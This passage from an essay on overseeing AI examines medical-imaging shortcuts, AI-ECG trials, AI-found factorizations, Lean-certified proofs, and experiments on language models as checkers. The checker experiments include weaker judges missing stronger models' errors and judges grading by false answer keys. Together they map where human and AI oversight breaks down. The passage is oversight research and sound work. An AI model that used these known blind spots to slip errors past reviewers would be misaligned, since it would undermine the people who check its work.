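When people can see neither the signal nor the shortcut, researchers have to work out how a model relying on each would perform if conditions changed. A model that relies on one hospital's typeface should fail at a hospital that uses a different one. But a test at an outside hospital can miss shortcuts that hospitals share. If most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a model that relies on the patient's position could do well at all of them. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut either. The retina model did worse at Moorfields because the patients were different, and it may have been using a real feature of the fovea that disease had destroyed.

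Another test is to compare patients who share the trait that the model may be relying on. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained a model to predict testosterone levels from images of the retinas of 3,000 people in Qatar. They measured its success by *R²*, the share of the differences between people that a model accounts for.

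| Training and test data | Testosterone (R²) | Age (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| A random half of the training data | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Women only | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Men only | 0.04 | 0.86 |

The first model seemed to predict testosterone fairly well. But men have much more testosterone than women, and the model had apparently learned to recognise sex. Among women alone or men alone, a model could predict almost nothing about testosterone. The second row shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause this, and the last column shows that retinas do contain information about age within each sex.

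The same retinal feature is therefore a real signal for one question and a shortcut for another. This model would not help a doctor find men with low testosterone, although an audit over all patients would show that its predictions were much better than chance.

Gerrits and colleagues also tested a simple formula that used only the suspected confounders, a person's recorded age and sex. The formula predicted testosterone better than the model did from photographs. The model was better at predicting blood pressure, which suggests that the photographs contain relevant information beyond age and sex.

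Researchers can also hide part of the image. Salman, Phadke and colleagues (2026) did this with another knee X-ray model in *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction*. The model predicts whether patients having one knee replaced will have the other replaced within five years. From a single frontal X-ray, it reached an AUC of 0.837, compared with about 0.68 for a formula based on 11 facts from the patient's records. The researchers had already blanked the edges of the images, where labels usually are. When they blanked everything else that looked like a label, the AUC fell by only 0.001.

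Hiding the knee joint also made surprisingly little difference. The AUC was 0.800 with the joint hidden and 0.802 with only the joint visible. Masking can't show whether the rest of the image contains real information, such as how the bones line up, or a shortcut other than a label. An image with a black rectangle is also unlike anything the model trained on, so a fall in accuracy may partly be due to the unfamiliar image. All the patients came from one institution, so the model has not had the kind of test that exposed the retina model's weakness.

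A model may not use a shortcut even when one is available. A common test is to replace the last layer of a disease-detection model and train the new layer to predict race. If that works, the model contains information about race, but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that the original last layer may give that information no weight. They recommend also comparing error rates between groups on test sets where each group has the same mix of ages and the same rate of disease. When they corrected for such differences, the gap in error rates between racial groups shrank.

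People can run all of these tests without being able to do the task, but they need to understand the subject well enough to know what to suspect. For example, someone has to know that testosterone differs between the sexes, or that hospitals print their own labels on X-rays. Experts may therefore still be the best people to design the audit, even if they can't check any of the individual answers.

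### Heart failure from an electrocardiogram

The retina model has no clinical use, as Korot and colleagues say, but hospitals already use a comparable system for the heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and routine, but doctors have had little success using it to spot a weak heart. For that they use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the *ejection fraction*, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. AI models can often detect a low ejection fraction from an ECG. Hodson (2026), in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*, reports that one such model, cleared by the US regulator, is on sale and that Medicare pays about $136 per assessment.

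In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this kind on 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital, none of them under the care of a cardiologist. The model assessed everyone's ECG, but doctors saw its alerts for only a randomly chosen half of the patients. In that half, they newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients within 30 days, compared with 1.1% in the other half. The numbers of echocardiograms and deaths were about the same in both halves, though 30 days is a short time in which to prevent deaths.

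The results for patients the model flagged show what the doctors did with its alerts.

| Flagged patients | Doctors saw the alert | Doctors did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 231 | 248 |
| Had a low ejection fraction on it | 79 (34%) | 50 (20%) |

Doctors who saw the alerts scanned a slightly smaller share of flagged patients than the other doctors did, but found a low ejection fraction more often. Since the same model had flagged patients in both groups, the doctors who saw the alerts seem to have chosen better which flagged patients to scan. They called in a cardiologist more often (for 29% of flagged patients, compared with 24%), which may be how they did it, although the researchers looked at this only after seeing the data.

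This suggests that doctors can partly check an answer they couldn't have produced. They had the patient's history and symptoms, which the model did not, and they could order a scan to find out whether an alert was correct. The option of a scan makes the ECG model easier to oversee than a model that predicts an event ten years away.

The pattern holds in other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined this trial with one in American primary care and hospital clinics and one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, for a total of 37,467 people. With the AI, doctors made 36% more new diagnoses (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or about one more for every 204 people screened. In the Taiwanese and American trials, only 20% to 34% of the flagged patients who had a scan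 had a low ejection fraction. The review's summary table rates the certainty of the evidence on diagnoses as low, partly because doctors knew which patients had the AI's help, although its text rates it as high. Another review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026), adds that neither the American nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show whether patients end up healthier.

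### What an audit can compare the answers with

An auditor of the retina model can check its predictions against the sex listed in the patient's record, which radiologists are unlikely to dispute. For a chest X-ray model, the auditor often has to rely on the opinions of other radiologists, who can disagree about what an image shows.

The difference affects how well an audit can measure an AI system's accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and the auditor compares its answers with those of a panel that is wrong 10% of the time. If the panel and the system make mistakes independently, they will agree on only 86% of the questions, and most of the disagreements will be the panel's mistakes. If the auditor uses a record that is wrong once in a thousand cases, the agreement will be 94.9%. If the panel and the system tend to make the same mistakes, the audit will count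 more of the system's errors as correct.

A system can therefore be easier to audit when nobody can check its individual predictions than when experts check them every day. How much easier depends on which patients have a correct answer on record and how soon it is recorded.

| Prediction | Reference standard | Who has one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from the retina | Patient record | Nearly everyone, immediately | Records can differ from genetic sex |
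| Low ejection fraction, from an ECG | Echocardiogram | Patients whose doctor orders one | Says nothing about the others |
| Replacement of the second knee | Surgical record | Patients followed for long enough | Surgery also depends on what patients and surgeons choose |
| Finding on a chest X-ray | Panel of specialists | Images the panel has read | Specialists can share mistakes |
| Severity of arthritis on a knee X-ray | Grade on a five-level scale | Images someone has graded | Readers apply the scale inconsistently |

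The knee surgery model's predictions can be checked against accurate records, but only after a wait of up to five years. Salman and colleagues audited a sample of the surgical records and estimated an error rate of 0.00%, whereas they describe the standard arthritis grades as inconsistent between readers. But of the 741 patients in their test set, only 268 had either had the operation or gone five years without it. For the rest, it was too early to tell whether a five-year prediction was right.

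The ECG trials did not check every prediction. In the Taiwanese trial, 398 of the 629 patients whose doctors saw an alert had no echocardiogram, so nobody knows how many of those 398 alerts were right. The trials could also undercount the patients with a weak heart whom the model missed, because their doctors had less reason to scan them. Mammography has the same problem, since women with a normal result don't usually have a biopsy. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing a random sample of patients, including some the model did not flag.

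A firm reference standard can also be applied too early to detect a disease. The review *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* summarises the first large evaluation of an ECG model, from 2019. The evaluation counted an alert as a false alarm if the patient's echocardiogram was normal. But patients with these false alarms were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as patients with no alert, so some of the apparent errors may have been early warnings.

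A firm standard also does not protect against shortcuts. The beer model's answers matched patients' reports far more often than expected by chance, and an audit on more patients from the same clinics would have shown the same agreement. To detect such shortcuts, the auditor needs good records from patients and places that differ from those the model trained on.

Predictions that are easier to audit also tend to be less useful. The auditor of the retina model can look up every patient's sex, but so can the doctor, who then doesn't need the model. Predictions are most useful when the answer is expensive to obtain or still in the future, but few patients then have a recorded answer. Hospitals can audit such a model on past patients and use it on new ones, as long as the new patients resemble the past ones.

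### Teaching people what the AI found

If researchers could find out which features a model uses, people might learn to see them and check individual answers. An early attempt to find these features used heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model. In Poplin and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists who looked at 100 such images reported that the maps for predictions of sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from smaller, weaker models that the researchers had trained for the purpose, so they don't necessarily show what the main model used. Heat maps also mark only a location, so people would still have to work out which feature there matters.

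In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested more specific ideas about how the model tells sex from retinal photographs. Their colleagues had suggested explanations ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. One theory was that women's retinas have a faint mosaic pattern, because each cell uses only one of a woman's two X chromosomes, and that the model detected this pattern. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so they would not have the mosaic. If the model had relied on it, it should have classified these women as men, but it classified 33 of 36 photographs as female, so the researchers dropped the theory.

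They then covered small patches of the photographs one at a time to see which patches affected the model's answer. In 80% of cases, the area around the optic disc mattered. After looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the blood vessels there tend to branch at different angles in men and women.

To find out whether people could use this, the researchers put a quiz online. It explained the angles and other visible features, gave people 50 photographs to practise on with immediate feedback, and then tested them on another 50. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, and the best reached about 70%, while the researchers' model was right on 82.9% of its test photographs. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. Photographs that people found easy were not especially easy for the model, so the model probably relies largely on something else.

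Measuring the features works better than judging them by eye. In Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues' *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024), someone marks the fovea, the edge of the optic disc and a few points on the blood vessels, and software calculates 42 measurements of angles, shape and colour. A formula combines these measurements into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). On average, women have a more oval optic disc, blood vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc.

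Among 1,653 people on a Japanese island, the index averaged 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group, so the two groups' scores overlap a good deal. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the index has an AUC of about 0.81 and classifies about 74% of people correctly. The researchers report an accuracy of 80.4% in people over 40, but that figure is closer to the estimated AUC, and Dieck and colleagues describe an earlier result from the same research group as an AUC.

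The index could serve as a second opinion. Suppose a checker questions the retina model's answer whenever her method disagrees with it. Suppose also that the model is right 86.5% of the time, and that the model and her method make mistakes independently.

| Checker's method | Accuracy of the method | Model's error rate when they disagree | Model's error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by eye after the quiz | 54% | 15% | 12% |
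| Measuring and using the index | 74% | 31% | 5% |

When someone judging by eye disagrees with the model, that is almost no evidence about whether the model is right. A disagreement between the model and the index more than doubles the chance that the model is wrong, though the model is still more likely to be right than wrong. The real benefit of checking against the index is probably smaller, because the model may use some of the same features as the index and so make some of the same mistakes.

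## When nobody had produced the answer but it can be tested mechanically

For some questions that people had failed to answer, a computer can confirm an AI system's answer almost beyond doubt, whereas an ophthalmologist who measures the blood vessels in a photograph learns only how likely the retina model is to be right. The person who runs the computer check doesn't need to know how the AI found the answer. These questions are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that people oversee AI better on tasks they can do themselves.

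### Factoring

The obvious way to find the two primes whose product is 8,051 is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division leaves no remainder, which happens at 83, the 23rd prime. Someone with a good eye may notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and get 83 and 97 at once. A checker only has to multiply 83 by 97, which takes neither the patience to try each prime nor the eye to spot the shortcut.

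RSA encryption, which protects data sent over the internet, relies on much larger numbers being hard to factor. RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number that nobody had publicly factored until 19 September 2026, when Stephen Weis of Anthropic did it with the company's model Claude. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

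*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which have 135 digits each. An ordinary computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second and confirm almost as quickly that both are prime. A person can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. These checks don't depend on Claude's work being sound, because if a bug had produced the wrong factors, or Claude had made them up, their product would not equal RSA-896.

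### How a proof checker works

Most mathematical claims are about what is always or never true, so they can't be checked the way a factorization can, by multiplying the factors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-produced results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 that are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs.

A general proof can also serve as a certificate if someone writes it in enough detail. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a formal proof as one that reduces every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify them mechanically. Lean is the programming language that mathematicians most often use for this. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person or an AI system would go through these steps:

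1. Define the terms. A whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* for which *n* = *k* + *k*.
2. State the theorem. If *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even.
3. Write the proof. If *m* = *k* + *k* and *n* = *j* + *j*, then *m* + *n* = (*k* + *j*) + (*k* + *j*), so *k* + *j* is the number that the definition requires.
4. Run the *kernel*, the small program at the core of Lean. It tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and theorems it has already accepted. Here it needs an earlier theorem which allows it to add numbers in any order.

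The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. But Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, adds that the kernel establishes a theorem only relative to the axioms and assumptions in the code. An author could assume what he is supposed to prove, so a checker should also look at the axioms the proof uses.

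Until recently, writing such a certificate took too long for most research results. Lee gives the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, which took a large team ten years to formalise. AI has cut the time to days or hours. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Armstrong describes how he and his collaborators formalised one of his papers, 145 pages long, in about 36 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and could do it in 30 hours by November.

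### What the checker leaves to people

If the person who defined "even" had let *k* be any number instead of a whole number, every number would be even, including 7, which is 3.5 + 3.5. The theorem would still be true and the kernel would accept it, but it would no longer be about even numbers.

The kernel can't detect this kind of mistake, because it has no access to what the author meant. Someone has to read the definitions and the statement and decide whether they match the original question. Lean can help a little, because a suspicious reader could ask for a proof that 7 is not even, which nobody could supply under the faulty definition.

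The theorem proved in Lean sometimes differs from the one announced. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem OpenAI proved in Lean was weaker than the one it announced. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed paper, but other copies of the same models had written that proof. If those models tend to misread a definition in the same way, the comparison could miss the error.

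Reading a statement is still far less work than reading a proof. One of OpenAI's October results, on the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page paper but a nine-line formal statement. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging the statement, because it takes its definition of the function from Mathlib, the library that Lean users share. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes a similar point about another release, where a checker reads 12 statements instead of 249 pages. Aaronson (2026) describes an extreme case in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading that proof at one line per second, day and night, would take about 200 days.

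To check the nine lines, a reader has to know what the zeta function is and which of its values the theorem is about, but needn't be able to prove anything about them. Checking these lines is the only step that depends on expertise, and people can easily put it off. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

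A missing certificate is much weaker evidence that a proof is wrong than a certificate is that it is right. About 42% of the 372 results came with a complete certificate. A reader who accepted only those would have set aside more than 200 others, although by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs and repaired 14. By the measures used for human checkers, she would have an error detection rate close to 100% but a low acceptance rate. She would still have some reason for caution, because OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", as Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection*.

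### Two results that experts accepted without following the proof

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most three edges. The conjecture held that, for all such shapes, the most edges you would need grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, because its textbook form moves along the edges of such a shape from corner to corner.

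Mathematicians had tried hard to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that most researchers in the field would not have bet either way. If someone had told them only "false", they would have been in much the same position as an ophthalmologist told "female".

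On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof with a Lean certificate. Huiberts believed the disproof because of the certificate, without looking at the proof. She could not have inspected the counterexample instead. An AI system told her that the smallest shape in the construction has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in the October release, is about the limits of approximation. One example is the problem of splitting a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof also has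 a Lean certificate, but that people had understood almost none of the new proofs when he wrote, a day after the release.

His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, so she was as well placed as anyone to check this one by reading it. But she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. To learn the basic properties of one component, she had to ask Astra, an OpenAI model, which pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper. Yet anyone who can run Lean can confirm that the formal theorem follows from its axioms.

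### When experts rework the proof

Another AI result from October 2026 was checked in a much more traditional way. It concerns two problems that students can solve, but for which nobody had found a much faster method. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A clever method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

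Computer scientists widely believed that no method could lower the exponent of 2 for 3SUM or 3 for APSP by any fixed amount. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes the blogger's notes from two years earlier, when he shared that belief mainly because so many people had tried and failed. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a proof by an internal Anthropic model that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

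The evidence for an improvement this small has to come from the proof, because nobody could confirm it by timing the program. If the methods were otherwise the same, the new one would need about 1% fewer steps for a list of a million numbers, and it would halve the steps only for a list of more than 10<sup>376</sup> numbers.

Besides looking for errors, Alman and Vassilevska Williams cited existing work in place of parts the model had needlessly invented, removed unnecessary algebra, and added references. The model's method relied on random choices, and they found a version that doesn't. They also strengthened the result so that it covers a potentially harder problem.

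This needed specialists in two fields, and Vassilevska Williams had come close to doing the task herself. Years earlier, she had proposed the same approach to her students, and one had tried it with different mathematical ingredients, without success. Her case fits the claim much better than Huiberts's does, because checking a proof by reading it takes nearly the same knowledge as writing one. *Ascertaining Learning* cites evidence about people with much less expertise. Undergraduates who were asked whether an argument proved a theorem were often wrong, and sometimes judged it by its format and symbols instead of its logic.

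But expertise would not have helped someone who judged the answer without the proof. A reviewer who rejected the 3SUM result because it contradicted expert opinion would have been wrong.

### Why most work has no such test

Factoring and theorem-proving share several features that make certificates possible. People can state the question exactly before they see an answer. The question contains all the information needed to settle it, so nobody has to measure anything. Whoever finds the answer can write down the steps that justify it, and fixed rules determine whether each step is correct.

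Most professional judgements lack at least one of these. A mammogram alone cannot prove that a woman has cancer, because a harmless cyst might look the same, so a doctor needs new evidence from a biopsy. A court may have to decide whether a driver took reasonable care. To define "reasonable" in Lean, a programmer would first have to settle what counts as reasonable in every situation, which is much of what the court is there to decide. Scientists judging whether a set of experiments supports a conclusion face the same difficulty, because they have no agreed rules for how much weight each experiment deserves.

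Parts of such work can still be tested mechanically. If an AI system drafts a legal argument, software can confirm that each case it cites exists and contains the words it quotes. But a lawyer has to judge whether each case supports the argument.

*Ascertaining Learning* makes the same distinction with a mathematical example. Anyone who knows some calculus can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it in. But this doesn't show whether the equation was the right one to use, for example whether a population grows exponentially or follows a logistic curve, which levels off at a limit.

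Suppose a population starts at 1,000 and at first doubles every year, and its surroundings can support a million.

| | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 8,000 | About 7,940 |
| After 15 years | About 32.8 million | About 970,000 |

If an AI system delivers either forecast, a checker can confirm that the arithmetic is right, but this doesn't show which model is better. A count of the population after three years probably wouldn't show it either. To judge the models, the checker has to know whether food or space will run out, which she would also have needed to know to choose the model herself.

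Osano argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that AI is most useful, and most tempting to trust, on tasks that have no short check, such as open-ended modelling and research-level argument. He adds that checking such work takes full competence and often more, since avoiding a plausible error is easier than spotting one. A checker can always set the AI's answer aside and start again, but the radiologists missed cancers with AI that they could find without it, which suggests that people often fail to do this.

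He argues the point about temptation but doesn't measure how far people trust AI on different tasks. His list also needs updating, because it includes the validity of a proof step among the things that have no short check, and Lean now provides one for formalised proofs. This doesn't affect the example of the population forecast, because making formal proofs easier doesn't show which model suits the population.

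### Knowing that a result is true and understanding it

A person can tell whether an output is right without understanding it. Huiberts could rightly accept the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture with no idea how it works. Many mathematicians also want to understand such results. Aaronson describes a race to understand the October proofs, and Kalai says the mathematician Jesus De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results on linear programming, including the Hirsch disproof.

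People worried about proofs they couldn't follow before these results. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. According to Defector, some colleagues celebrated, others were appalled, and people asked whether a proof that no human could verify was a proof at all. Lean largely resolves the doubt about verification, because anyone can rerun the check, but the check doesn't explain why four colours are enough.

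Mathematicians also relied on results they didn't fully understand long before AI produced any. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. The company Axiom Math formalised it with AI in late 2026 and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

Mathematicians who lack understanding of a proof lose, among other things, material for further work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says the real innovation in one of his papers was the definitions that made the theorem possible, rather than the theorem itself, and these definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. Formalising a proof can also produce such insights. Lee describes a sphere-packing project in which people replaced a technical part of the original proof with a more direct argument,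 because the original part would have taken too long to formalise. An AI system that can write hundreds of thousands of lines in two days has less need for a simpler argument, and people who leave formalisation to it may learn less.

Understanding also affects what people do with a true result. A company that knew only that the Hirsch conjecture had been disproved might conclude that its planning software, which uses the simplex method, could become hopelessly slow. Huiberts knows that real programs don't move from corner to corner the way the textbook method does. Among other tricks, they slightly alter the limits in the problem. She and her colleagues had already shown that a version of the method that does this runs in polynomial time.

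## Language models as checkers whose ability can be varied

Most answers don't come with a formal certificate like the one for the Hirsch disproof, and how well someone checks them may depend heavily on their own ability at the task. Experiments on people measure this poorly, partly because someone who has already solved a problem can't easily check an answer to it as if the problem were new.

Language models allow a cleaner experiment. A researcher can have a model attempt a problem dozens of times, then ask the same model, with no memory of those attempts, to judge another model's solution to it. The researcher can repeat this with models that solve few problems and models that solve nearly all of them. Models differ in ways other than ability, so a correlation across models doesn't prove that ability makes them better or worse checkers. But researchers can also train a single model and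 measure changes in how well it solves problems and how well it checks solutions.

### Fifteen models that solve and check

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 models without an answer key. Where possible, half of the solutions were wrong. Overall, models that solved more problems were clearly better checkers.

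How much better the stronger solvers were at checking depended on the difficulty of the problems, which Zhou and colleagues measured by the 15 models' average success rate on each one. On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, checking ability rose almost linearly with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better checkers. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and didn't rise at all on the other two kinds of question. The table compares pairs of checkers on mathematics problems.

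| How often the 15 models solve the problems | Doing ability of two checkers | Their balanced accuracy as checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | About 40% and 60% | About 70% for both |
| 40–50% | About 50% and 80% | About 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% | Nearly 100% for both | About 10 points apart |

A correlation above 0.9 means the results lie close to a line, but the line need not be steep. In the middle row, a 30-point difference in doing ability goes with a difference of only about 5 points in checking. In the last row, the two checkers solve the problems equally well, so something else must explain the gap in their checking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one of them is better at noticing subtle mistakes in another model's reasoning.

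Solving ability helps because the checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. On hard problems their own answer is often wrong, so they reject correct solutions. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, 39% of the wrong rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Checkers did not consistently catch fewer wrong solutions on harder problems, because a checker's own wrong answer rarely matches the wrong answer it is checking.

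When there are only a few possible answers, this method can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, since none matches its own answer, so its acceptance rate is 0%. If the wrong solutions are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, so its error detection rate is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%. Zhou and colleagues say this is why checkers scored below 50% on the hard reasoning questions.

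### Better systems make errors that are harder to catch

A checker's success also depends on which model made the errors. As a checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions that a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave to a set of mathematics problems, but only 17% of those that a strong model, Qwen3-32B, gave to the same set. The checker's own ability to solve the problems was the same in both cases.

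Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never reach a final answer. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. The drop from 68% to 17% may be partly due to the checker and the stronger model both being Qwen models, which may make similar mistakes. But nearly all the checkers were worse at detecting stronger models' errors.

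Filtering out solutions that a checker judges wrong can make up for much of a model's weakness. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's solutions were correct 10.3 percentage points less often than the larger Gemma2-27B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. But when the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a filter than a much weaker checker. A company that tests its reviewers on an old system's errors could therefore badly overestimate how many of a new system's errors they will catch.

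### Giving the checker the right answer

If checkers fail because they can't work out the answer, an answer key should help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* on 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Analysts with finance degrees labelled six models' responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses, either grading one at a time or choosing the correct one of a pair.

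The table shows how well GPT-4o's choices between pairs agreed with the analysts' labels. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Answer key | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

With an expert's answer as a key, GPT-4o judged responses to the questions it couldn't answer almost as well as responses to the rest, so it had mainly lacked the right answer. Its own answers to these questions were useless as a key because they were wrong. The questions are probably harder to judge for other reasons too.

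The quality of the reference answers can matter more than the ability of the judge. When grading single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more when it had expert answers (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own (0.52). When grading pairs, GPT-4o agreed with them more (0.64 against 0.56), though that difference could be due to chance.

The answer key has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. GPT-4o's answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, worked about as well as answers written by experts. Krumdick and colleagues checked the answers to 40 questions from an existing test for chatbots, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

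A judge given an answer key also has to use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in the key with false ones and asked models to grade responses by the new key. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the false answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on that set, and by no more than 3 on any of the four sets of questions.

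These judges had to grade by the key, even though disregarding a false key would be sensible for a judge whose job was to find the truth. A checker could likewise disregard a correct record if it contradicts something she firmly but wrongly believes. This is less likely when an ophthalmologist checks a patient's sex against the record, because she can't form an opinion about it from the photograph.

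### Recognising an answer before being able to give it

The models that Zhou and Krumdick tested date from 2025 or earlier. More recent experiments suggest that a model's ability to check a task depends less on its ability to do the task than the overall correlation implies.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) changed ability directly by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a substance that cures a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. As training went on, the researchers tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could tell if a proposed cure was right.

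The models learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to name the cure but remained better at recognising it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different models, because the same model could check a fact when it could hardly produce it.

Models could also be good at answering a question but poor at checking answers to it. When the researchers trained the models on a new answer to the same question, the models gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one, which was now wrong, alongside it. The new training sentences did not include any statement that the old answer no longer held.

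Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 when they tested them on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither give nor recognise the figures for older and less widely reported events. They could recognise but not give the figures for better-documented events, and could do both for the best-documented ones.

These results seem to conflict with the finding in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. A checker needs to know the same fact but can apparently know it less well. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas those in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* were mistakes by models trying to answer correctly, which may be harder to reject.

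### Newer models and Olympiad proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment with newer models. Two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models judged AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded every proof. The researchers didn't measure how many of the problems each judge could solve, but leading models usually do much better than small ones on problems like these.

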